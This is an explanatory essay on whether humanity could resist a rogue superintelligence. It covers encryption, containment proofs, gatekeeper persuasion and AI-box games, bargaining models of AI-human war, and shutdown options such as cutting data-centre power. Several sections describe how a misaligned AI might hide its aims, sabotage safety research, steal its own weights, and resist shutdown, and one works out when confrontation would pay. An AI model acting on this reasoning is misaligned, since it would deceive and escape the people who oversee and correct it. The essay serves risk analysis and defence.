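The one-time pad can be proven secure. Alice and Bob share a string of random bits as long as the message, use it once and destroy it. Wherever the pad has a 1, Alice flips the matching bit of the message, and wherever it has a 0, she leaves the bit alone. If AIvan intercepts a 1, the original bit could have been a 1 paired with a 0 in the pad, or a 0 paired with a 1, and the pad bit was equally likely to be either. So if AIvan thought there was a 70% chance that a one-bit message meant "yes", it will still think so after intercepting the message. More computing power would not help, because the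 intercepted message contains no information about the original apart from its length.

One-time pads are inconvenient because Alice and Bob need a fresh pad as long as everything they ever send, and they have to deliver it and keep it secret. The proof also doesn't cover cases where an AI reads the message on Alice's computer before she encrypts it, or persuades Bob to reveal it.

### Unbroken schemes in 2026

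AI systems found weaknesses in several encryption and signature schemes during 2026, which shows that a scheme nobody has broken offers much less assurance than one proven secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two improved attacks that researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version. Neither attack affected any system in use.

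The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). An AI model then worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics that roughly halved the effective strength of its keys. Recovering a secret key in the smallest test version had taken about 2^64 operations, and the new attack needed only 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK from consideration as a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard.

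Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents worked with cryptographers in November to find cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA, an older system. The length of a key can be a misleading guide to its security. Trying every 1024-bit key would be even more hopeless than trying every 256-bit one, but an attacker can break RSA by factoring a large number into its two primes, which takes vastly less work.

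Anthropic also published quantum algorithms for lattice problems, a type of mathematical problem on which several newer encryption standards rely. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms beat earlier methods only when the lattice structure's degree, a measure of its size, is far larger than the 256, 512 or 1024 used in the standards. Ryan says that no practical attack exists, but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standard keys.

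In the most serious announcement, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the schemes. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. They added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so people had been relying on schemes weaker than they knew.

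Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems earn trust by "surviving repeated attempts to break them". Surviving those attempts is good evidence that a system can resist attackers as able as those who have already tried, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a superintelligence. HAWK had been under review for two years when a better attacker found a weakness in it. But no discovery of this kind could weaken a correctly used one-time pad, so defenders could reserve it for the few messages that matter most. The 2026 results also helped the defence, because the people using the models reported the weaknesses they found, whereas a hostile AI would keep them secret.

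### Whether a superintelligence can be contained in principle

Mathematics limits defenders as well as attackers. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The press covered the paper widely, often as proof that nobody could ever make a complex AI safe.

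The proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can take any program with any input and always work out correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would make this possible:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always gives the right answer about whether a program will harm people.
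2. Take any program T with any input. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, so the new program causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs for ever.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether T stops, simply by testing the new program. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so Harm cannot exist.

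"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input would be the state of the whole world. From these assumptions, the paper concludes that no algorithm could solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to the programs on a phone. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers need to understand particular programs, whereas the proof shows that no procedure works for every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Developers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that a complex AI might still be very hard to predict in practice.

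The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Locking an AI away and never letting it act would fail this test, because the lock would block harmless actions too. A checker that approved only the programs it could prove safe would also fail, because although it would never approve a harmful program, it would reject a great many harmless ones.

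People can switch off real computers, unlike the theoretical ones Turing described. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods, and say that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is as small as they like but never zero. The defenders in this scenario don't need zero risk. Once an AI has attacked openly, they no longer have to predict whether it is harmful, and they can cut the power to a data centre without knowing what the program inside would have done next.

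### Persuading the people with access

An AI that could not break a safeguard might persuade someone to open it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt might give the AI away. They suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by dividing a secret among them. A key can be split into five pieces so that any three rebuild it while any two reveal nothing about it, which is the same kind of guarantee the one-time pad provides.

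If each person decides independently of the others, the chance of persuading all of them is the product of the individual chances. If five people each have a 30% chance of giving in, all five will give in about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5). The table shows how quickly this protection weakens as the AI becomes more persuasive or the rule becomes looser.

| Chance of persuading each person | If all five must agree | If any three of the five are enough |
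|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 16% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% |

The method works well if the AI is only fairly good at persuading people. But if it could persuade each person nine times in ten, defenders would need 44 people to bring its chance of persuading them all below 1%.

The multiplication also fails if the same thing could sway everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has a threat or an argument that works on all five people, and that otherwise each of them gives in independently 22% of the time. Each person's overall chance of giving in is still about 30%. But the chance that all five give in is now just over 10%, about forty times higher than if their decisions were fully independent, and adding more people could never bring it below 10%. An open attack would make shared failures more likely, since everyone would hear the same frightening news and might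 face the same threat. Choosing people who live in different places and get their information from different sources would help somewhat.

The number of places to protect matters too. If a thousand sites each had a 0.24% chance of being breached, independently of the others, the AI would have a 91% chance of breaching at least one. Losing one site would be a disaster if the AI needed only one to win, but perhaps manageable if it needed hundreds.

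Rules that require agreement can also hinder the defenders. If five people all had to approve shutting down a data centre, and the AI had a 30% chance of talking each of them out of it, the AI would block the shutdown 83% of the time. If any one of them could order it, the AI would block it only 0.24% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require many people's consent for releasing something dangerous and only one person's for switching something off, though a single person could then also cause a damaging false alarm.

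### The AI-box games

Much of the pessimism about persuasion goes back to role-plays that Yudkowsky started in 2002. He was answering people who said developers could keep an AI on sealed hardware, talk to it only through text and refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

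After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI's player could use any argument, honest or not, but could not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper had to choose freely to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing a release phrase did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for the agreed time, and neither player could ever reveal anything except the outcome unless both agreed.

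*AI-Box Experiment*, a later summary, counts five games, three won by the AI's player and two by the gatekeeper. Other people have since played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports a win in each role and says Yudkowsky's rules are lacking in several ways. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI's player losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

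The wins show that some people who expect to refuse will change their minds, even when the persuader is only human, but they reveal very little about how often this would happen. Three wins in five games is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were also not a random sample, because Yudkowsky came to accept only opponents who recommended boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Since the players did not publish their conversations, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper, who would know that releasing the AI could have real consequences. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

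The rules also left out the defences that matter most here. A gatekeeper who asked for a week to think could be told that the week had passed, and could not consult friends or insist that the AI convince a committee. A commenter on the lost game pointed out that a sensible person would sleep on the matter and ask some other clever people. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee of gatekeepers as a future idea but did not have time to run them. So the best-known games did not test the safeguard that RAND's researchers propose. They also concern an AI that might be friendly, whereas gatekeepers facing an open attack would know that the AI was unfriendly.

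### Safeguards in practice

Safeguards that are sound in theory can fail in use. Keeping a computer off the internet does not guarantee its security. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reached equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Shielding does not help if someone inside carries the information out. If people of ordinary intelligence can get past these defences, having them in place is no reason to expect them to stop a superintelligence.

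This objection is strong against the safeguards that exist today, but it doesn't show that better ones are impossible. Most such failures happen because people build or use a safeguard badly, and enough money and discipline can prevent some of them. Governments protect a few things, such as nuclear weapons, far more carefully than they protect most others. Protecting everything an AI could use to do serious harm would be a much larger job. An AI might not need to defeat every defence. It could kill a small part of the population and threaten the rest until they gave in, so the defenders would have to make even limited attacks very difficult.

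Hardening also takes years. American and British authorities aim to move to encryption that resists quantum computers by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). After finding the new weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is fast, but both companies are rich and have strong reasons to hurry. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in weeks, most of the world would still be using its old defences. Waiting for the attack would be a poor alternative, since Vermeer concludes in another RAND study that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world.

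The defenders' hardest problem, as in the cavalry comparison, is a weapon based on science they don't have. New science threatens some safeguards more than others. No discovery in physics would change the arithmetic of a one-time pad, though an AI might use a new kind of sensor to read the pad through a wall. Good encryption also wouldn't protect against a weapon that didn't need access to anyone's computers. RAND's approach can therefore protect particular systems from particular kinds of attack, but it can't show that an AI has no other way to win.

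Unlike efforts to make each AI safe, defences at the point of harm work no matter who built the AI, so they would also help against a criminal or a hostile government using an obedient one. But somebody has to pay for them before the danger is obvious, and many decision-makers do not yet believe it exists.

### The obstacles in the story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable that gets past one obstacle after another and takes over the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats each obstacle as a place where people could have stopped it. More cautious researchers might have taken it as a warning when Sable began to think in a language that its developers' tools could not interpret. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories might have made it harder for Sable to steal a copy of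 itself and to start a pandemic. Kraus also suggests having cheap, fast language models continuously check an AI's memories and messages for signs of malice.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the story is only one example, and that an AI blocked on one route would look for another. That is a fair reply, so nobody can work out humanity's chances by counting the obstacles in the story. But several routes share early steps. Almost any plan becomes harder if the AI cannot copy itself out of its developer's computers, so securing those computers would protect people against many plans, including ones nobody had thought of.

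Kraus also finds it implausible that the people in the story pay so little attention. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The story looks too pessimistic on this point. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were testing how well their unreleased models could break encryption, and they reported the weaknesses they found to the US government. Such tests might not catch an AI that was hiding its aims, however.

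Kraus accepts that an AI could greatly speed up research, but he thinks that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be difficult, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. Only laboratory evidence can show how long such an AI would take. If it needed several years, it would have to fight with existing machines, most of which people control, and the defenders could use those years to replace weak encryption and secure the most dangerous sites. If it needed a few weeks, the defenders could add very little to what they had already built.

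## When open attack would pay better than hiding or bargaining

The AI would choose when to attack, so how long the defenders had to prepare would depend largely on its reasons for attacking. The scenario assumes that it cares more about destroying its opponents than about staying hidden. But for most goals an AI might have, destroying opponents is only a means, and it would attack openly only if that served the goal better than hiding, obeying or making a deal.

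### Waiting until it is sure of winning

MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* agrees with Yudkowsky that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would hide its aims until it was confident of winning with its first strike. If people saw it do something hostile before then, MIRI expects the purpose would be to cause chaos or distract important decision-makers.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote the IAI essay on patience, thinks the wait could last for decades. The AI would spend that time winning trust, gathering resources and becoming part of energy supply, finance, health care and government. People would become so dependent on it that they could barely resist.

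Waiting is also risky, even for an AI that doesn't age. An AI that waits thirty years has to keep the same goals and avoid exposure while researchers find better ways to examine AI systems and developers build stronger ones.

If strong AIs do wait, people should not expect to see one fail. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think a clumsy disaster that people survived would almost necessarily come from a much less capable AI. They also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They worry that people would learn the wrong lesson from a disaster they survived. If a terrorist used a weak AI to cause a pandemic, for instance, developers might say the world needed a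 stronger AI to defend it.

This conclusion holds only if a superintelligence can judge its own chances well. It might have read everything people have written about war, but nobody has fought an AI, so it would have little direct evidence of how governments would respond. It could be far better than people at science and still attack too soon because it misjudged how governments would respond.

### Reasons to attack early

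Some AIs could lose their chance to take over by waiting. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers often retrain and replace their models. An AI might expect training to change its values before it was strong enough to take over, and so make a clumsy or partial attempt before that happened. *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that an AI of roughly human ability might expect its testers to discard it, and would know that stronger AIs with different goals were coming. If it valued success highly enough, it might try to take over despite very poor odds.

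Even so, a weak AI might do better by staying hidden. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI in March 2028 that pretends to be cooperative while pursuing its own aims. The AI finds several security flaws in its data centre but never attempts a takeover, because none offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of getting caught. Instead it sabotages safety research, and a more capable successor takes over later. The sabotage benefits the first AI only if the successor happens to want similar things or rewards it for the help, and Redwood Research doubts that the first AI could count on either.

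An AI's reasons for attacking also depend on how far ahead it looks. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a case in which no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. An AI that wants only to score well on a task that ends sooner has no reason to help with a takeover. It might even report other AIs' plans if that improved its score. An AI with very long-term goals would plan for the takeover from the start. So the most likely early attacker is an AI that cares about the distant future but doesn't expect to be running then. Frequent retraining could produce AIs in that position.

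An early open attack would suggest that the AI was weak, in a hurry or expecting a shutdown. The defenders would probably have a better chance against such an AI than against one that had been free to choose when to attack. An AI that attacked after long preparation would presumably have waited until it was almost certain to win.

Humanity's chances might be better against an open attack but still poor. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a tabletop exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut down servers around the world. Securing everything took them months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that they had lost. The exercise is weak evidence about a real attack because it reflects what the players found plausible, but it shows that informed people did not think an early warning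 would be enough.

### Attack compared with obedience

A simple model shows how patience and the fear of shutdown affect the choice. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a misaligned AI that can either comply with people or confront them. It has four quantities:

- *r* is the reward the AI gets in each step of time while it is running.
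- γ (gamma), the discount factor, measures patience. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now, and γ is less than 1.
- *p* is the chance in each step that people will shut down a compliant AI, after which it gets nothing.
- *C* is the one-off cost of confrontation. An AI that pays it also misses that step's reward, but nobody can ever shut it down again.

A compliant AI gets *r* now. It gets the next reward only if it survives the step, so that reward is worth γ(1 − *p*)*r*, the one after is worth γ²(1 − *p*)²*r*, and so on. The whole series adds up to *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). After a confrontation the rewards shrink only because of impatience, and they add up to γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ), less the cost. In Saklakov's main example γ is 0.99 and *p* is 0.01:

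- Complying is worth *r* ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = *r* ÷ 0.0199, or about 50.25*r*.
- Confronting is worth 0.99*r* ÷ 0.01 − *C* = 99*r* − *C*.
- Confronting is better if *C* is below about 48.75*r*.

This AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk. The next table applies the same formula to other values. Saklakov works through the cases in the first, fourth and fifth rows.

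| Patience (γ) | Chance of shutdown per step (*p*) | Highest cost at which confrontation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75*r* |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8*r* |
| 0.99 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7*r* |
| 0.5 | 50% | never pays |

The impatient AI in the last row would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting and faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, because it would rather have this step's reward than protect a future it hardly values. The patient AI in the third row gains nothing by fighting because it faces no risk of shutdown. But that result depends on the model's assumption that the AI gets the same reward per step before and after it takes over. An AI that wanted as much energy or computing power as possible could gain a great deal by taking over, even if nobody was ever going to switch it off.

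Saklakov also assumes that a confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led people to switch the AI off, the value of attacking would fall in proportion to the chance of success. In the main example, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success (50.25 ÷ 99) for attacking to be worth more than obeying, even if attacking had no other drawback. An AI unsure of winning might therefore keep obeying for a long time, which fits MIRI's picture of a patient superintelligence.

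The other important assumption is that waiting adds nothing to the AI's strength, so the AI in the model either attacks at once or never does. If it were growing stronger, it would often do better to comply for now and attack later. Suppose the attack itself causes the AI no losses, and its chance of success is 90% now and will be 91% one step later. Delay reduces the value of winning by about 2%, half from impatience and half from the risk of shutdown, but the AI collects another step's reward in the meantime, so on balance it should wait. If the chance of shutdown during that step were 10%, it should wait only if it would be almost certain to succeed afterwards.

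An AI that would otherwise have waited might attack because it expected people to act against it. If people had to shut down an AI they suspected, they would be safer doing so without notice than announcing the shutdown weeks ahead.

But Saklakov's use of "confront" covers disabling an off-switch or evading oversight as well as using force, so a reason to confront people is not always a reason to attack them openly. If an AI could make itself safe from shutdown by slipping away quietly, it would avoid most of what it would lose in a fight. The model shows why a patient AI might want to escape human control but doesn't specify how it would do so.

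Saklakov also models people's response, as a game in which they either trust the AI or move first to shut it down. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting and people know this, they should move first. The AI can foresee that, so it has no reason to keep cooperating. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting. This argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. People could trust an AI for years if it hid its aims well, or attack one that meant no harm because it seemed to be hiding something.

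### What both sides would prefer to a war

The AI might also make a deal. Most conflicts between states never become wars, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out a bargaining model of war based on this fact, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper, applied it to AI. Suppose that the two sides are competing for resources worth 100, that the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that a war would cost each side 10:

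- The AI expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will not accept less than 50.
- People expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting, so they will let the AI have up to 70.

Both sides should therefore prefer any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 to war. The width of this range equals the total amount the war would destroy, because avoiding war leaves that amount for them to share.

Now suppose that the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 0.5 from the fighting itself. It expects 98.5 from war. People can expect practically nothing, so they would let it have anything up to 100. Both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, but the range has shrunk to those that give the AI between 98.5 and 100. People would keep at most 1.5, and the AI would be only slightly better off than if it fought, so even a small doubt could lead it to reject a deal. If it saw a 2% chance that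 people would cheat and leave it with nothing, it would value an offer of the entire 100 at only 98 and would fight for the expected 98.5 instead.

Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares the case of a much stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills, where bargaining models don't apply, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens. The second calculation gives the same result. However, this limit depends on power, and a superintelligence might not have much of it at first. An AI that could outthink every human scientist but had no factories, weapons or secure computers might well have only a 60% chance of winning, or far less. The bargaining model would apply to that AI until it gained the means to act on what it knew.

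An AI disaster might be like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the summary that Goldstein posted online. But an AI that worked out when to attack and how people would react could understand an offer, though it might want nothing that people could give.

### Why they might fail to agree

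Wars happen even though both sides could do better by settling, and Goldstein thinks some of the usual reasons would be especially strong between people and AI. One is that the two sides might disagree about who would win. In the first example, suppose people put the AI's chance of winning at 30% while the AI still puts it at 60%. People now expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so they will give the AI at most 40, but the AI still won't accept less than 50. Disagreement can rule out a deal in this way whenever the gap between the two estimates, in percentage points, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from the war.

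A gap of 30 points seems quite possible. Armies can study each other's past wars and count each other's tanks, but people and AIs have never fought a war, and test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fight. AIs and people might also draw different conclusions from the same facts, and either side might bluff. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident because they will still think of AI as a docile tool. If people felt certain of winning, they would offer the AI no more than the 10 they would lose by fighting.

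Misjudgement could also explain why a weak AI would attack. It would have as little evidence as people do, and if it greatly overestimated itself, it would turn down offers it should accept.

Changes in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose that there is a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year, and that the winner of a war this year takes both. War costs each side 10. The AI's chance of winning is 20% now but will be 90% next year:

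- If people wait, the AI will demand at least 90 − 10 = 80 next year, which leaves them no more than 20.
- Even if the AI let them have the whole of this year's prize, they would end up with at most 120.
- If they fight now, they can expect 80% of 200, less 10, which is 150.

People would therefore do better to attack now, even though a war would leave less for both sides to share. The AI could promise to keep its demands low next year, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He notes that Fearon found bargaining could still prevent war if power shifted gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous. AI might cause them because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AIs might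 improve themselves.

An AI that expected people to attack for this reason might strike first. But in the example it would have only a 20% chance of winning, so it could expect just 30 from a war this year (20% of 200, less 10). It would do better to conceal how fast it was growing, since it could then claim at least 80 next year. So a shift in power gives the weaker but rising side a reason to hide, and gives people a reason to act early if they can see the shift coming.

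Some of the concessions people and AIs would bargain over would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right to self-improvement. The AI would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off-switch, and people would be weaker if they let it improve itself even a little. Neither side can easily compromise, because each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

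His remaining reason concerns how destructive a war would become more than whether it would start. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising the same obvious stopping places, such as a shoreline, a border or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Each side holds back because it expects the other to. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

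People and AIs might share few limits at which both would stop fighting. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its computers may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such limits deliberately, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. That could help with an AI that wanted a place of its own, but it would also give a hostile one somewhere to prepare.

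### Deals with weaker AIs

The best time to make a deal would be while the AI was still weak. Redwood Research is thinking of AIs with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI would expect its developers to replace it, so it could gain more from even a modest offer than from fighting. In return it might reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage or warn people about flaws in their security. A powerful AI that always wanted more resources would probably ignore a modest offer and try to take over.

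The main obstacle Redwood Research identifies is that the AI might not believe people would pay. An AI is not a legal person and could not take its developer to court. Redwood Research therefore suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold money for the AI and represent its interests. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that people cannot, but this would mostly help AIs deal with one another.

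*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about trust but describes other obstacles. An AI company cannot promise a share of the far future on behalf of its government, let alone humanity. There may also be very little time to make a deal. If AI improved quickly, developers might go almost directly from an AI they could control without a deal to one that nothing they could offer would satisfy.

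*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a more general arrangement, in which AIs would have basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they could gain more from trade than from violence. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still break out in many ways. In the bargaining model, trade adds to what both sides would lose in a war and so widens the range of settlements. But trade would do little to restrain an AI that could take everything by force and run it without human help.

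These deals would do little good once an open attack had begun, unless the AI had misjudged its chances and wanted to stop. They are useful because they make an early attack less likely and give a weak AI a better option than hiding until it is strong.

### Whether it would fight at all

Some critics doubt that a misaligned AI would ever choose to fight people. They argue that it would more likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because animals and human groups with conflicting interests usually do one of these. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves catch rodents there instead, and may keep other predators away. Swimmers avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and people rarely think about plankton.

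The critics add that greater ability would not in itself make violence more likely, because it would make people easier to avoid or work with as well as easier to destroy. That seems right, and it means that intelligence alone is not enough to predict an attack. The critics' animal comparisons are less convincing. People leave jellyfish alone because jellyfish cannot switch them off or build something to replace them, whereas people could do both to an AI, at least at first. Even an AI that ignored people might endanger them, just as people have wiped out many rainforest species that they had nothing against.

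Much of the argument about cooperation uses an analogy with ants. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour. It argues that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them, but that people and an AI could communicate. *Comparative advantage and AI* replies that people would never think of signing a trade agreement with ants, and instead take what the ants have or leave them alone. It also says that Europeans took far more from Native Americans than they traded for, even though they could talk to each other.

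Trade would therefore protect people only to the extent that the AI needed them. It would need them most at the beginning, while they still ran the power stations and factories, which is also when an attack would be least likely to succeed. As it replaced human workers with machines, it would have less reason to keep the peace and become more able to win a war. The argument that the AI would cooperate thus applies mostly to the early period and much less to later ones.

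Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, thinks an AI might attack because people could harm it. He argues that most writers on AI risk worry about an AI that carries out its task in a disastrous way its makers did not foresee, and neglect one that deliberately tries to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. If the AI and humanity could each destroy the other, the result might be all-out war. Efforts to control AI might then cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

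Totschnig probably overstates the neglect, since Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis already implies that almost any AI with long-term goals would have a reason to resist shutdown. But his warning is consistent with Saklakov's arithmetic. When the chance of shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the largest loss the patient AI would accept in order to fight falls from 48.75*r* to 8*r*. An AI that trusted people to leave it running would have less reason to attack them for fear of being shut down.

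However, the AI might also want people's energy, land or computers, and a promise to leave it running would not remove that motive. If people had given up the off-switch to reassure it, they would have lost their best chance of stopping it while it was still weak.

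## Whether governments could stop an attack under way

How much warning an open attack gives, and how much that warning helps, depends on where the AI is running when the attack begins and whether anyone has prepared a response.

### The off switch

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) argues that turning the AI off, which is most people's first idea, probably wouldn't work in the worst cases. People designed the system, so they should be able to switch it off, but an AI with many copies has no single machine to turn off. Even ordinary commercial models already run in several data centres at once.

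Yudkowsky and Soares make two replies in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page of their book's online supplement. The first is that companies don't like turning off their sources of income. When developers saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone would need to run it elsewhere), they kept the models online and explained each incident away, for example by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. The second reply, which also appears in their book, is that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. By the time its operators noticed, it could be running on computers that people would not or could not turn off.

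The point about companies is much weaker in an open attack, because it describes people who don't yet believe they are in danger. A company that had ignored warnings for years would find it much harder to keep a data centre running while the AI inside was killing people, and a government would have strong reasons to overrule it.

The point about timing relies on stealth, which the AI gives up when it attacks. But an AI that can choose when to attack only needs to stay hidden until it has escaped. By the time the attack warned people, they could no longer switch the AI off, so MIRI's reply would still hold almost entirely. The reply is much weaker if the AI attacks early, in a hurry or by mistake, because people could switch it off if its only copy were still in one building.

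An AI might also fall between these cases, with a few copies on other people's computers but still needing its developer's data centre for most of its work. Shutting down the data centre would weaken the AI without destroying it. People could then search openly for the remaining copies, with help from companies and the public. They could hardly do this while most people still thought the AI was harmless.

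### Cutting the power

Even an AI in a known building might be hard to stop quickly. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut off such an AI's electricity both swiftly and lawfully. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly.

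| Step | Who would have to act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
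| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force other companies to disconnect the building | Network companies | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Backup power could keep an AI running after a government cut off its grid supply. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own supplies. Governments could also have difficulty finding the building where the AI was running, because the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

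Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations, and the model's original developer has no control over the result. Over several weeks, the AI gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving the firm false records of its activity. If the firms involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts to get the AI shut down.

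They chose this case because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were in danger, so the legal problems would matter less in an all-out attack than in their example. Those problems could still cause delays in the first hours, while officials were unsure how serious the attack was. Breaking the law would also not help anyone find the building or stop its generators.

The earlier steps could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI had compromised the systems for controlling it, or because people could not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A hostile AI would try to cause all of these failures at once. An open attack would make it harder for the AI to keep developers from acting and officials from agreeing, but it would not restore control of a compromised system. Colgan and colleagues also accept that pulling the plug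 is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect the move and order a shutdown.

### Three emergency measures

If the AI had already spread around the world, cutting power to one building would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three more drastic measures that could in principle have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people often suggest such options without asking how well they would work or how much harm they would do.

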